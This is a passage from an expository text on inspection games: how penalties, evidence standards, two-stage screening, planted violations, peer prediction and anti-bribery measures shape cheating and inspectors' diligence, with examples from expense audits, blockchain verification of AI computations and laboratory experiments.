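| Average theft by those who stole, repeated task | €4.14 | €4.76 | €5.00 |

With fines, the two procedures deterred theft about equally, as Png's result predicts. With the repeated task, a smaller share of people stole under the severe procedure, the only statistically significant difference in that share between any two of the four combinations. Those who still stole took more, so there is only weak evidence that the severe procedure reduced the total stolen.

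Rizzolli and Tremewan suggest that severe procedures and unpleasant work express stronger disapproval of theft than lenient procedures and fines do, though they did not measure disapproval directly. Part of their evidence is that the size of a participant's punishment mattered about equally in all four combinations of procedure and penalty, so a stronger response to the punishment itself does not explain the difference.

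The punishments were also small. Participants would pay only 1.66 euros on average to avoid the task, so stealing cost them about 0.66 euros in expected punishment and could gain them 5 euros. A purely selfish participant who cared only about the average payoff would have stolen everything under either procedure. The experiment therefore mainly measured how punishment affects people who are already somewhat reluctant to steal.

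Even if the severe procedure deters more people, it punishes many more innocent people. In the groups facing the repeated task, it would punish about 26 innocent people per 100 participants, compared with 4 under the lenient procedure, and there would be about 14 fewer thieves. The difference in innocent people punished is larger when violations are rare. If 5 per cent of 1,000 checked claims contained padding, the severe procedure would punish 475 honest employees and the lenient one 95.

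### The cost to those who comply

At the lowest inspection rate that deters padding, an honest employee's average loss from false accusations is

a × f × F = g × f / (t − f),

or about 0.59 per claim. The penalty cancels out. Doubling it allows the employer to halve the inspection rate, so half as many honest employees face a false accusation but each loses twice as much. If the employer doubles the penalty without reducing inspections, the average loss doubles to about 1.18.

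The table compares these cases per 1,000 claims. In the first two columns, the employer decides case by case. In the last, it commits to keeping the old inspection rate.

| | F = 50, 23.5% checked | F = 100, 11.8% checked | F = 100, 23.5% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded claims | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| Padded claims found | 11.7 | 5.9 | 0 |
| Honest employees accused | 11.1 | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| Total loss to honest employees | 556 | 556 | 1,176 |

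In the last column, nobody breaks the rules, so every accusation is wrong. The same is true of any policy that deters everybody but uses imperfect checks. With a penalty of 50, committing to an inspection rate just above 23.5 per cent costs the employer about 0.47 per claim and honest employees about 0.59. An employer that counts only its own costs therefore overlooks more than half of the total. If the penalty is a fine, the employer gains what honest employees lose, but nobody gains it if the penalty is dismissal.

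Concentrating the loss on fewer people need not make it worse for employees who dislike risk, because that dislike also makes them easier to deter. For the earlier employee, who has savings of 200 and values wealth by its square root, the risk of a false accusation at the lowest deterring inspection rate is as bad as a certain loss of about 0.60 per claim, whether the penalty is 50 or 100. The case against large penalties is stronger if the employer fails to reduce inspections, or if losing 100 does lasting damage that the square root does not capture, such as ending a career.

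Honest employees can also avoid the risk by not making claims. Somebody owed 0.5 for a bus fare would do better to pay it himself, and others may turn down business trips. Suppose the benefit of making a claim is spread evenly between 0 and 5 across employees. With an average loss of 0.59, about 12 per cent of them would not claim, and with a loss of 1.18, about 24 per cent would not. Counts of violations and accusations do not include these missing claims.

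Png solved this by combining the penalty with a subsidy for taking part. If the employer adds 0.59 to every claim, honest employees break even on average. The subsidy doesn't weaken deterrence, because employees receive it whether or not they pad their claims. If the penalty is a fine, the money wrongly taken from honest employees is just enough to pay for the subsidy.

The employer could instead pay the subsidy through the checks, giving 2.5 to everybody it clears and reducing the penalty to 47.5. An employee who is cleared still ends up 50 better off than one who is penalised, so padding is no more attractive than before. When checked, an honest employee has a 95 per cent chance of gaining 2.5 and a 5 per cent chance of losing 47.5, and so on average neither gains nor loses.

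Chakraborty and McAfee, in *Let the Punishment Fit the Crime*, extended Png's analysis to people who gain different amounts from a violation. They found that if people care only about their average payoff, a single schedule of penalties and payments can give everybody the same incentives as perfect evidence would, at least approximately, provided the evidence can distinguish all the patterns of behaviour that the authority wants to charge differently. If checks instead lead to an accusation in 90 per cent of cases both for padded dinners and for invented trips, no payments based on the verdict can make inventing a trip cost more on average than padding a dinner.

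### How much evidence to require

An auditor usually finds some evidence but not perfect proof, so someone has to decide how much evidence justifies an accusation. Suppose a check can have four results.

| Result of the check | Share of correct claims | Share of padded claims |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing odd | 80% | 4% |
| Minor discrepancy | 15% | 6% |
| Serious discrepancy | 4.5% | 40% |
| Restaurant has no record of the dinner | 0.5% | 50% |

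The employer can accuse an employee over any discrepancy, only over one that is at least serious, or only if the restaurant has no record. The middle option gives the familiar rates of t = 0.9 and f = 0.05. The table shows what each option requires when the penalty is 50 and the employer checks just enough claims to deter padding.

| Accuse if there is at least | t | f | Inspection rate needed | False accusations per 1,000 claims |
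|---|---|---|---|---|
| a minor discrepancy | 0.96 | 0.20 | 26.3% | 52.6 |
| a serious discrepancy | 0.90 | 0.05 | 23.5% | 11.8 |
| no record of the dinner | 0.50 | 0.005 | 40.4% | 2.0 |

Accusing people over minor discrepancies is the worst choice here. It requires more checks than the middle option and leads to more than four times as many false accusations. Minor discrepancies are more common in correct claims than in padded ones, so punishing people for them gives employees less reason to be honest.

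The other two options trade off the number of checks against the number of false accusations. The middle option needs the fewest checks because it makes the difference between t and f as large as possible. But if 5 per cent of claims contain padding, an employee with a serious discrepancy has only a 32 per cent chance of being guilty, so the employer would be punishing people who are probably innocent. Requiring that the restaurant have no record avoids about 9.7 false accusations per 1,000 claims but requires about 169 extra checks, or roughly 17 for each false accusation avoided.

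An employer should therefore choose the stricter standard if it loses 20 from every false accusation, or if carrying out a punishment costs more than 17, for instance because the firm must replace a dismissed employee. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013) justified a bias against wrongful convictions on the grounds that they create the cost of punishment, which wrongful acquittals avoid. This argument doesn't assume that convicting the innocent is morally worse than acquitting the guilty.

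*In dubio pro reo* (Nicita and Rizzolli, 2014) reaches a similar conclusion from psychology. If people dislike risk, or feel losses more strongly than equal gains, wrongful convictions can weaken deterrence more than wrongful acquittals. The paper uses this to explain why criminal courts demand stronger proof than civil courts.

The employer can also spend more on getting each verdict right. *How Optimal Penalties Change with the Amount of Harm* (Rasmusen, 1995) models a society that chooses both the penalty and how much care courts take to avoid error. In this model, a small increase in the harm from a crime can sometimes justify a sudden jump in both. This is likely because larger penalties make wrongful convictions more damaging, which makes care more worthwhile, and careful courts make larger penalties safer to use.

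### Why a larger penalty can lead to fewer convictions

Whoever decides whether to convict may demand stronger evidence when the penalty is larger, because a wrongful conviction then does more harm. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, criticised earlier models for assuming that policy makers can choose the probability and size of a fine independently. If courts convict only when there is no reasonable doubt, raising the penalty lowers the probability of conviction, so making every penalty as large as possible may encourage crime. Andreoni concluded that penalties should increase with the seriousness of the offence.

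Suppose a manager rules on the auditor's findings, and the firm checks 23.5 per cent of claims. With a penalty of 50, the manager accepts a serious discrepancy as proof, and the expected penalty is just enough to deter padding. If the penalty rises to 80, he may rule against an employee only when the restaurant has no record of the dinner. Padding a claim then adds 0.235 × 0.495 × 80, or about 9.3, to an employee's expected penalty. This is less than the gain of 10, so employees start to pad. A penalty of 100 would raise the figure to about 11.6 and deter them again, provided the manager did not demand even stronger proof.

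A reasonable-doubt standard can also prevent all convictions if the manager takes into account how rare violations are. The jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A manager who follows this ratio convicts only if guilt is at least ten times as likely as innocence. In the example, a missing restaurant record is 100 times as common among padded claims as among correct ones. If 1 claim in 20 is padded, the odds of guilt are 1 to 19 before the check and 100 to 19, or about 5 to 1, when the restaurant has no record. Even this evidence, the strongest in the example, is too weak for a conviction because the odds are still below 10 to 1.

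If nobody is ever convicted, padding cannot stay that rare. For the odds of guilt to reach 10 to 1, there must be at least 1 padded claim for every 10 correct ones, a violation rate of about 9 per cent. If doubling the penalty leads the manager to require odds of 20 to 1, the violation rate has to rise to about 17 per cent. A larger penalty therefore increases violations, because the violation rate cannot stay below the level at which the manager is willing to convict. The employer could avoid this by gathering stronger evidence.

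*Optimal Magnitude & Probability of Fines when Courts Dislike Punishment* (2018) recommends lower fines because a court that dislikes a severe punishment may convict the defendant of a lesser crime instead of acquitting.

Laboratory evidence for Andreoni's theory is mixed. Baumann and Friehe's *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt* (2015) tested it with 504 participants in Bonn, in groups of three. One player could gain 5 points by taking 10 or 20 from another. A third player saw a black or white ball as evidence and decided whether to deduct 10 or 20 points from the first as punishment. The amount taken and the penalty varied between groups. The ball matched what the first player had done with a probability between 60 and 100 per cent. The instructions explained that the value of this evidence depends on how common taking is. If a fifth of players took points, a black ball that was 90 per cent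 reliable would correctly indicate taking only 69 per cent of the time.

Participants punished 65 per cent of the time after seeing a black ball and 18 per cent after a white one. They responded strongly to the reliability of the evidence, but the size of the penalty had no significant effect on whether they punished. One result did fit Andreoni's theory. When the harm was low, guilty players were more likely to escape if the penalty was larger, though this effect did not appear when the harm was high.

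Baumann and Friehe compare their results with a 2014 experiment by Eberhard Feess, Markus Schramm and Ansgar Wohlschlegel, in which the same participants faced three different penalties. Those participants punished significantly less often when the penalty was highest, perhaps because seeing several penalties drew their attention to its size. The penalties in Bonn were also small, worth 4 or 8 euros, and players took points in 41 per cent of decisions. A manager deciding whether to dismiss somebody for a rare offence would be imposing a larger penalty for a less common violation.

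### A cheap screen before a costly review

An employer can reduce false accusations without giving up much detection by checking claims in two stages. Suppose a computer compares each claim with the employee's calendar at a cost of 0.1. This screen flags 90 per cent of padded claims and 10 per cent of correct ones. The auditor then reviews every flagged claim at the usual cost of 1, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, and accuses an employee only if the review also points to padding.

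The table compares this policy with reviews alone for 1,000 claims, 50 of which are padded. It assumes that mistakes in the two stages are independent.

| | Cost of checks | Padded claims found | Honest employees accused | Share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every claim | 1,000 | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| Review 240 claims at random | 240 | 10.8 | 11.4 | 49% |
| Screen every claim, review those flagged | 240 | 40.5 | 4.8 | 90% |

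The screen flags 45 padded and 95 correct claims. About a third of the claims that reach the auditor are therefore padded, instead of a twentieth, which makes his verdicts much more reliable even though his own accuracy hasn't changed. For the same money, the employer finds nearly four times as much padding as with random reviews and accuses fewer than half as many honest employees.

Full deterrence also becomes cheaper. With a penalty of 50, the employer needs to screen only about 25 per cent of claims if it reviews every claim that the screen flags. When nobody pads their claims, this costs about 50 and leads to 1.2 false accusations per 1,000 claims, compared with 235 and 11.8 for random reviews.

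An employer that decides case by case also benefits from screening. Screening a claim and reviewing it if flagged breaks even when about 1 per cent of claims contain padding, compared with 5.5 per cent for a review alone. The equilibrium violation rate falls accordingly, which changing the penalty could not achieve.

These gains depend heavily on the two stages making independent mistakes. An unusual but genuine dinner, such as one arranged at the last minute with no receipt, may fail both the calendar screen and the auditor's review. In the worst case, the screen flags every correct claim that the auditor would misjudge. He then wrongly accuses half of the honest employees whose claims reach him, and the overall false-positive rate is still 5 per cent. Only 46 per cent of accusations would be right, slightly fewer than with reviews alone. A second stage helps most when it uses different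 evidence, such as a call to the restaurant instead of another look at the calendar.

Employees may also learn what the screen looks for. An employee who pads only dinners that match a calendar entry will never be flagged, so the auditor will never see his claims. To deter him, the employer would have to review about 23.5 per cent of unflagged claims at random, the same rate it needed without a screen.

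## Keeping inspectors at work when they find almost nothing

Random reviews deter padding only if the auditor carries them out. A firm's owners can pay him for completing 200 checks per 1,000 claims, but if every claim is correct, an auditor who approves 200 claims unread may hand in the same report as one who rang 200 restaurants to check.

### The verifier's dilemma

Computer scientists call this problem the verifier's dilemma, a name from a 2015 paper by Loi Luu, Jason Teutsch and colleagues about blockchains, which are public ledgers that many independent computers maintain together. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (Jain, Saxena and colleagues, 2016) explains that computers called miners race to add the next entries to the Ethereum blockchain for a reward. Miners are also supposed to check each other's entries, but nobody pays them for it, and a miner who skips a slow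 check gets ahead in the race. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, blame the dilemma for a split in the Bitcoin ledger that disrupted the network in July 2015.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) state the dilemma as a theorem in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*. Suppose that inspectors can report only "pass" or "fail", honest work always passes an honest check, and checking costs something. Then no system of payments has an equilibrium in which the inspected party always works honestly and the inspectors always check.

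Suppose there were an equilibrium in which all work is correct and inspectors still check it. Every check would end in a pass, so an inspector who reported a pass without looking would send the same report, receive the same payment and save the effort of checking. He would do better to stop checking, so this cannot be an equilibrium. This holds even if his pay depends on other inspectors' reports or on what comes to light later, because skipping the check changes neither. A larger reward for catching violations does not help, because he never expects to collect it.

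The problem remains when violations are rare but not absent. Zhao and colleagues show that for any limit on the reward, inspectors do best not to check once the violation rate is low enough. In the expenses example, the reward that makes a check break even is

b = (c + w) / q − w = 2 / q − 1.

| Violation rate | Catch reward needed | Average number of checks per catch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39 | 20 |
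| 1% | 199 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,999 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 19,999 | 10,000 |

Large rewards also tempt people to stage violations. Suppose the owners pay the auditor 199 in cash for each catch, and the penalty is 50. An employee can agree with the auditor to pad a claim and get caught. The employee loses 40 and the auditor gains 198, so they have 158 to share. Only a penalty of at least 208 would make this unprofitable. Teutsch and Reitwießner give a similar example from their system. Someone who submits a false result forfeits a deposit of 10 units of currency, and whoever exposes it expects to receive 1,000. One person playing both roles under different names would make 990. Their system therefore requires deposits larger than the expected payout.

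### Checking AI computations that others have run

A customer who pays a provider to run a large AI model may be unable to tell whether the provider ran it or made up an answer to save computing costs. A cryptographic proof can show that the provider ran the model, but producing one takes more than 1,000 times the computation and memory of running the model itself, according to *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024).

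The opML system accepts an answer unless somebody challenges it. The provider puts down a deposit, runs the model and posts the answer, and others can rerun the model during a challenge period. If a checker gets a different answer, the two sides compare the halfway points of their computations to find which half contains the disagreement. They repeat this until they reach a single step, which the blockchain carries out itself. A computation of a million steps takes only about 20 rounds.

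Disputes are therefore easy to settle, but somebody still has to rerun the model to find out whether an answer is false. Conway and colleagues analyse this as a game. Running the model costs C. A checker gains R by exposing a false answer and loses L if a false answer goes unnoticed. A provider gains B from an unnoticed false answer and loses a deposit S if caught. In equilibrium, the share of false answers is C / (R + L), and the probability of a check is (B + C) / (B + S).

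These formulas are the same as those for the break-even rate and the inspection rate in the expenses example, but with different letters and no extra cost for needless checks. Conway and colleagues put the cost of producing 1,000 tokens (word fragments) with the model GPT-3.5 at $0.001. If a check costs that much and a checker gains $1 more from exposing a false answer than from missing it, 1 answer in 1,000 is false, however large the deposit.

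Adding checkers may not ensure that anyone checks, even though one honest checker is enough to defeat a false answer. Conway and colleagues calculate that if each of ten checkers has an even chance of being malicious, at least one is honest 99.9 per cent of the time. But this assumes that every checker who is not malicious does the work. All ten face the same cost and the same small chance of catching a false answer, so if one finds checking unprofitable, the others probably do too. Hentschel, Zamski and colleagues (2019) also conclude in *Flow*, a design for another blockchain, that adding checkers does not solve the dilemma.

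Jain and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that at least one capable participant, or a fixed share of participants, will check. Teutsch, a co-author, later rejected this kind of assumption. He and Reitwießner doubted that anybody would keep donating computing power to a large public system without a reason.

### Planted violations

If inspectors stop looking because violations are too rare, the principal can plant some for them to find. David Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) analyses a principal who occasionally asks a worker in secret to shirk, and pays the inspector for reporting it. The inspector does not know when this has happened, so he has to look.

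Suppose 1 per cent of employees' claims are padded, and the owners plant false claims until these make up about 4 per cent of the total. Of every 1,000 claims, about 40 are then planted and 10 are padded by employees. This returns the auditor to the break-even rate of 5 per cent, provided he cannot tell planted claims from the others and receives the same 39 for finding a planted claim as for finding a padded one.

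Planting does not make inspection much cheaper, because the auditor's rewards have to cover the cost of his checks either way. If he checks 200 of the 1,000 claims, he finds about 8 plants and 2 padded claims and collects 39 for each, or 390. Without plants, the owners would have to pay him 199 for each of the 2 padded claims, or 398. Plants help by replacing a few very large rewards with a larger number of ordinary ones. With a penalty of 50, staging a violation for a reward of 39 would leave the auditor and the employee 2 worse off between them.

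Planted claims also keep the auditor checking when there are no real violations. If they make up slightly more than 5 per cent of claims, checking pays even if no employee ever pads. The auditor would then like to check everything, but the owners can limit him to just over 200 checks per 1,000 claims, which is enough to deter padding with a penalty of 50. This costs them about 0.39 per claim in rewards, plus the cost of making the plants, compared with 0.4 for committing to the same inspection rate directly. The scheme still relies on the owners keeping a promise, because they could save money by planting fewer claims. But the auditor will notice if he stops finding any, and the owners can publish a list of the plants afterwards.

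Teutsch and Reitwießner plant deliberate errors in TrueBit, their system for paying strangers to carry out computations. The person who does a computation, called the solver, prepares a right answer and a wrong one and submits a code for each that identifies the answer without revealing it. A random draw he cannot predict then decides which answer he must present. In about 1 task in 1,000, he must present the wrong one, and a checker who objects wins a jackpot. Checkers do not learn the result of the draw until they have decided whether to object. The solver then has to reveal the right answer, so the customer still gets it.

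Errors planted this rarely require large jackpots, since each jackpot must pay for about 1,000 checks. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that customers would have to pay a surcharge of 500 to 5,000 per cent of the cost of the task. The surcharge is this high partly because they want each task to have several checkers, who choose their tasks at random. If the surcharge pays for six checkers per task and an attacker controls a sixth of them, the chance that no honest checker examines a particular false answer is less than 1 per cent. Teutsch and Reitwießner say that the right surcharge must be found partly by experiment, because people may demand more for irregular winnings than for steady pay.

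Planted errors lose their effect if inspectors can tell which cases don't contain one. In TrueBit's original design, a solver could prove that he had not been forced to present a wrong answer by publishing the secret number he had contributed to the draw. Checkers who knew there was no jackpot to win might ignore the task, and a false answer of his own could get through. A later version confiscates the deposit of a solver who publishes his number in this way and gives half of it to whoever reports him.

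An attacker can also drive checkers away. TrueBit shrinks the jackpot sharply as more people object, so nobody gains by objecting under several names. But an attacker who finds a forced error can object a hundred times and reduce everybody's winnings to almost nothing. Honest checkers may then leave, and the attacker can submit a false answer that nobody checks. To prevent this, Teutsch and Reitwießner propose that checkers keep choosing tasks at random and decide whether to stay by the number of other checkers, not by recent winnings.

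Planted fakes must also be hard enough to find. Zhao and colleagues point out that if a fake is wrong throughout, an inspector who checks a small part will find an error and have no reason to examine the rest. A fake that is wrong in only one place gives inspectors a reason to check thoroughly, but someone has to do nearly all the work honestly to produce it.

### Plants that do no harm

Zhao and colleagues found a way around this difficulty in AI model training. A company that trains a model for someone else could save money by skipping part of the work. In their scheme, the company divides the training into stages and records a code for the model's state after each one. Inspectors repeat randomly chosen stages and compare the results. The rules fix the random numbers used in training, so honest work can be reproduced exactly.

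The company also marks some stages, called flags, by training them with a different set of random numbers that the rules also allow. Flags are as valid as the other stages, so they do not damage the model. If an inspector repeats a stage with the normal numbers and gets a different result, he tries again with the numbers for a flag. There are two kinds of flag, and he has to say which he has found. If there were only one kind, he could report a flag whenever his first attempt failed, without checking whether the stage was a flag or a fraud.

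The inspector earns a reward for each flag he identifies and pays twice that amount if he reports a flag as a normal stage. If a fifth of stages are flags, Zhao and colleagues set the reward at more than 11 times the cost of repeating one stage. At that level, their guarantee that inspectors will do the work holds as long as no more than about 3 per cent of companies cheat. The scheme therefore suits a population in which nearly everybody is honest, where ordinary rewards for catching cheats fail.

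Because the rules now fix the number of stages to check, a larger penalty allows fewer checks, as Becker described. Suppose training has 1,000 stages, the company receives twice what the work costs, and no other company is competing for the job. If a company caught cheating only loses its payment, checking 31 stages is enough to guarantee honesty under the formulas of Zhao and colleagues. If it also pays a penalty equal to the payment, 2 stages are enough. Five inspectors repeat each chosen stage, so their total work falls from about 16 per cent of the original training to 1 per cent, not counting the extra attempts for flags.

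Zhao and colleagues tested the scheme on small image-recognition models. It detected every attack that falsified all the stages, while attacks that falsified only some of them could succeed, depending on the settings. The experiments ran on a single computer, so they did not test how inspectors behave when their own money is at stake.

### Proof that the check was done

Another approach is to make the inspector report something he could know only by doing the check. The owners could ask the auditor to write down the table number from the restaurant's records for every dinner he checks. They would then compare some of his entries with those records. Skipping a check of a correct claim saves him 2. If the owners test 1 entry in 50, a fine of more than 100 for a false entry makes checking worthwhile for him, even if no employee ever pads a claim. The verifier's dilemma theorem no longer applies,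 because the report contains more than "pass" or "fail".

Hentschel and colleagues built such a proof into Flow. One group of computers carries out transactions, and another checks them by repeating parts of the work. Each run leaves a detailed trace, such as the contents of the processor's memory at every step, and repeating the whole computation is the easiest way to obtain it. A checker uses the trace to create a secret key and signs its own name with that key. Others can confirm that two computers used the same key, but they cannot work out the key or reuse another computer's signature.

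Flow splits each block of transactions into up to 1,000 parts. Each checker's secret key determines which parts it examines, so nobody else can predict the choice. With 1,000 checkers, two thirds of them honest, each needs to check only 32 parts to keep the chance of missing an error in the block below one in a million. Each checker does little work, but together they check each part 32 times on average.

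opML's version is a kind of roll call. The provider first posts a code calculated from its own address and the answer. Each checker can calculate a similar code from its own address and the answer, and must respond if the code falls below a certain threshold. A checker who has not worked out the answer does not know whether to respond, and forfeits a deposit G if it gets this wrong. If p is the probability of having to respond, checking pays whenever

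p × G > C,

even if nobody ever posts a false answer.

Conway and colleagues suggest a deposit of $1 and a response probability of 0.1 per cent for a computation that costs $0.001. At these values, p × G equals C, so a checker would be indifferent between checking and not checking, and the deposit would have to be slightly larger to make checking worthwhile. They put the extra cost at $0.002 per request, which is twice the cost of running the model and doesn't include the checker's own run.

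The roll call has another weakness when there are few possible answers. If the answer must be yes or no, a lazy checker can calculate the provider's code for each and see which one matches. He then knows what the provider answered without having checked whether it is right. More generally, proofs of this kind fail if somebody who has done the work shares the result. Hentschel and colleagues acknowledge that Flow's proofs offer no protection if the computer that did the work colludes with its checker.

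These methods also require a check that gives the same result every time. Even honest runs of an AI model can differ slightly because machines round numbers differently, so opML uses restricted arithmetic, which slightly reduces accuracy. An auditor judging whether a dinner served a business purpose leaves no comparable record to check.

### Comparing inspectors' reports

Sometimes the inspectors' employer has no way to find out which reports were right. The employer can then use *peer prediction*, which means paying each inspector according to how his report compares with those of others who examined the same case. Paying only for agreement does not work when almost every case is correct, because inspectors can all report "correct" without looking and still be paid.

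Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, therefore combine peer prediction with planted flags. Assuming that the other inspectors are honest, they look for payments that make an inspector gain if he checks and reports truthfully, and lose if he checks and misreports or reports without checking. They prove that such payments exist for two inspectors under fairly general conditions. In larger groups, each inspector receives the average of his payments from comparisons with all the others.

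Suppose two auditors examine the same claims, a fifth of which were planted to test them. A check costs 1 and always gives the right answer. The table shows one set of payments that meets the conditions.

| | Other auditor reports a plant | Other auditor reports a correct claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditor reports a plant** | 2 | −1 |
| **Auditor reports a correct claim** | −10 | 2 |

An auditor who checks every claim always agrees with an honest colleague and earns 2 − 1 = 1 per claim. An auditor who reports every claim as correct without checking loses an average of 0.4 per claim, since 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4. Reporting every claim as a plant also loses 0.4. If only 5 per cent of claims were plants, the penalty of 10 would have to rise to 46 to keep the average loss from reporting every claim as correct at 0.4.

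The scheme depends heavily on the assumption that the other inspectors are honest. If both auditors report every claim as correct without looking, each receives 2 and spends nothing on checks, so each makes twice as much as an honest auditor. Neither gains by starting to check alone, so this is also an equilibrium. *It Takes Two* also covers inspectors who collude or act maliciously, but only if they are a small part of the group. Owners who keep a list of the cases they planted can expose lazy auditors directly and hardly need peer prediction. Peer prediction is more useful on a blockchain, where the participants trust no central record.

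The table compares the remedies for a firm whose owners want 200 of every 1,000 claims checked and whose employees pad 1 per cent of their claims.

| Remedy | Pay that covers the auditors' costs | Other costs | Fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch reward of 199 | 398 | a penalty of at least 208 to prevent staged violations | violations become rarer still |
| Plants, about 4% of claims | 390 | making about 40 plants | the auditor can recognise plants |
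| Proof of each check | about 400 | testing some of the proofs | someone shares the results of a check |
| Two auditors and plants | about 780 | making about 40 plants | both auditors agree not to look |

### Bribery and collusion

An inspector who does look may still take a bribe to hide what he finds. With a penalty of 50, the auditor earns 39 by reporting a padded claim and the employee would pay up to 50 to keep him quiet, so any bribe between 39 and 50 leaves both better off.

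Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models this problem with a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence about the agent, which he can hide but not invent. To prevent collusion, the principal has to pay the supervisor at least as much for revealing evidence as the agent would pay him to hide it, or change the agent's contract so that the agent has less to hide. In the expenses example, the owners would have to raise the catch reward to 50, or to 100 if the penalty were 100.

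Unlike Tirole's supervisor, the auditor can stage a violation. If the reward is 50, he and an employee together gain 9 by doing so. Staging is profitable whenever a cash reward exceeds 41, and bribery is profitable whenever it is below 50, so no reward prevents both. Doubling the penalty only raises these limits to 91 and 100.

Another solution, which Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), is to make the job too valuable to risk. A bribe leaves the auditor at most 11 better off than reporting the claim. If the owners discover 1 bribe in 10, he will refuse if losing his job would cost him more than 110. With a penalty of 100, a bribe can leave him 61 better off, so the job has to be worth at least 610 more to him than the alternative. Larger penalties therefore make honest inspectors more expensive. To limit the cost,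 Becker and Stigler suggested that enforcers pay a sum when they take the job, earn income on it while they serve, and get it back when they retire, unless they have been dismissed for misconduct.

Somebody still has to discover the bribes. Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée, in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993), considered a firm with an internal auditor, who may collude with the manager, and an external auditor, who will not collude but costs more. The firm can do best by sending the external auditor only some of the time. If he reviews a tenth of the claims that the internal auditor has cleared, a bribe carries the 1-in-10 risk of discovery used in the example. When this deters all bribery, however, he finds nothing either, so the firm needs one of the remedies above to keep him at work.

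Plants also discourage bribery. If they make up 4 per cent of claims and real padding 1 per cent, four fifths of the violations the auditor finds are plants. If he offers to keep quiet for money, a real offender would pay up to 50, but whoever submitted a plant would pay nothing and report him. The offer therefore brings him at most 10 on average, compared with the 39 he earns by reporting the claim. Even with a penalty of 100, it would bring at most 20.

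This protection depends on the auditor not knowing whom he is dealing with. An employee who is a friend can tell him in advance which claim is really padded. In the AI training scheme of Zhao and colleagues, the company knows where it has placed the flags and could tell an inspector. Their scheme therefore uses five inspectors and follows the majority. If one inspector colludes with the company, the others have to check 60 per cent more stages to keep cheating unprofitable. If two collude, the others have to check four times as many, and three colluding inspectors would outvote the honest ones.

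## What laboratory experiments with people show

In equilibrium, a larger penalty lowers only the inspection rate, and a larger reward for catching violations lowers only the violation rate. This requires each side to adjust until the other is indifferent between its options, and real people may not adjust that precisely. Company records are a poor test because nobody knows how many padded claims went undetected. In a laboratory, the experimenter sees every violation and can change one payoff while holding the others fixed.

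### Larger penalties

Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, tested the prediction about penalties with 196 participants. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, describe an experiment at the University of Leipzig with the same design and number of participants. The two papers almost certainly use the same data, so they count as one test.

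Participants first earned some money in a knowledge quiz. The computer then made half of them potential thieves and half inspectors for 30 rounds, forming new groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors each round. A thief gained 5 points by stealing from the other potential thief, who lost 10. Each inspector was responsible for one potential thief and could pay 5 points to find out whether that person had stolen, earning 10 if so. A caught thief lost 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. Some sessions began with the small penalty and some with the large one.

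In the notation of the expenses example, g = 5, F = 6 or 25, c = 5, b = 10 and w = 0. The predicted theft rate is 5/10, or 50 per cent, with either penalty, while the predicted inspection rate falls from 5/6 to 5/25 when the penalty rises from 6 to 25. The observed ranges in the table cover the middle half of the rounds.

| Order of penalties | Penalty | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
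|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small first | 6 | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| Small first | 25 | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| Large first | 6 | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |
| Large first | 25 | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |

Inspectors checked less when the penalty was larger, as Tsebelis argued they would. But inspections fell by about 15 percentage points, compared with a predicted 63, according to slides from a talk Rauhut gave in 2006. Theft, which was predicted to stay the same, fell by about 21 points.

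The inspectors' behaviour gave the thieves good reason to steal less when the penalty was large. With the large penalty, inspectors checked roughly 42 per cent of the time, so a theft lost 5.5 points on average (5 − 0.42 × 25). With the small penalty, they checked about 55 per cent of the time, and a theft gained 1.7 points on average. A thief who knew these rates and cared only about money would have stolen in every round with the small penalty and in none with the large one. The thieves responded to their own penalty more than the equilibrium predicts, but less than the actual inspection rates justified.

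Behaviour was also still changing in the sessions that began with the small penalty, where theft rose by about 19 percentage points every 15 rounds, after allowing for the change in penalty. The other sessions showed no such trend. Rauhut compared the choices with fictitious play, a learning model in which people expect others to keep acting as they have on average so far, and concluded that participants learned only slowly. Tsebelis had expected violations to fall after a penalty rose and then return as inspectors inspected less. Fifteen rounds with each penalty may be too few to see the return.

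### Larger rewards for inspectors

In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) divided 200 participants into citizens, who could steal from each other, and inspectors, who could pay to catch them. Larger rewards for catching thieves reduced theft, as the equilibrium predicts. They also led to more inspections, which it does not predict.

In Rauhut's terms, a change in one side's payoffs has an "own incentive effect" if it changes that side's behaviour and a "strategic incentive effect" if it changes the other side's. Both effects appeared in both experiments. For the expenses example, Rauhut's results suggest that a larger reward for catching padding would reduce padding but also lead the auditor to check more, so owners who pay for the auditor's time should budget for the extra checks.

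Who pays or receives the money also matters. *Encouraging compliance* (2014) compared fines for people who break a rule with bonuses for people who keep it. Standard theory predicts that fines reduce violations in this game and bonuses increase them. In the experiment, fines did reduce violations. In theory, fines can have this effect when the inspector keeps the money. If the employer in the expenses example instead pays a bonus of 5 to everyone whom a check clears, checking a correct claim costs more, so padding rises from 5 to about 15.6 per cent and the inspection rate falls from 20 to about 18 per cent. Png's payments to people who pass a check avoid this problem only because his authority does not decide case by case whether checking is worthwhile.

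### Sanctions and rewards in a lasting relationship

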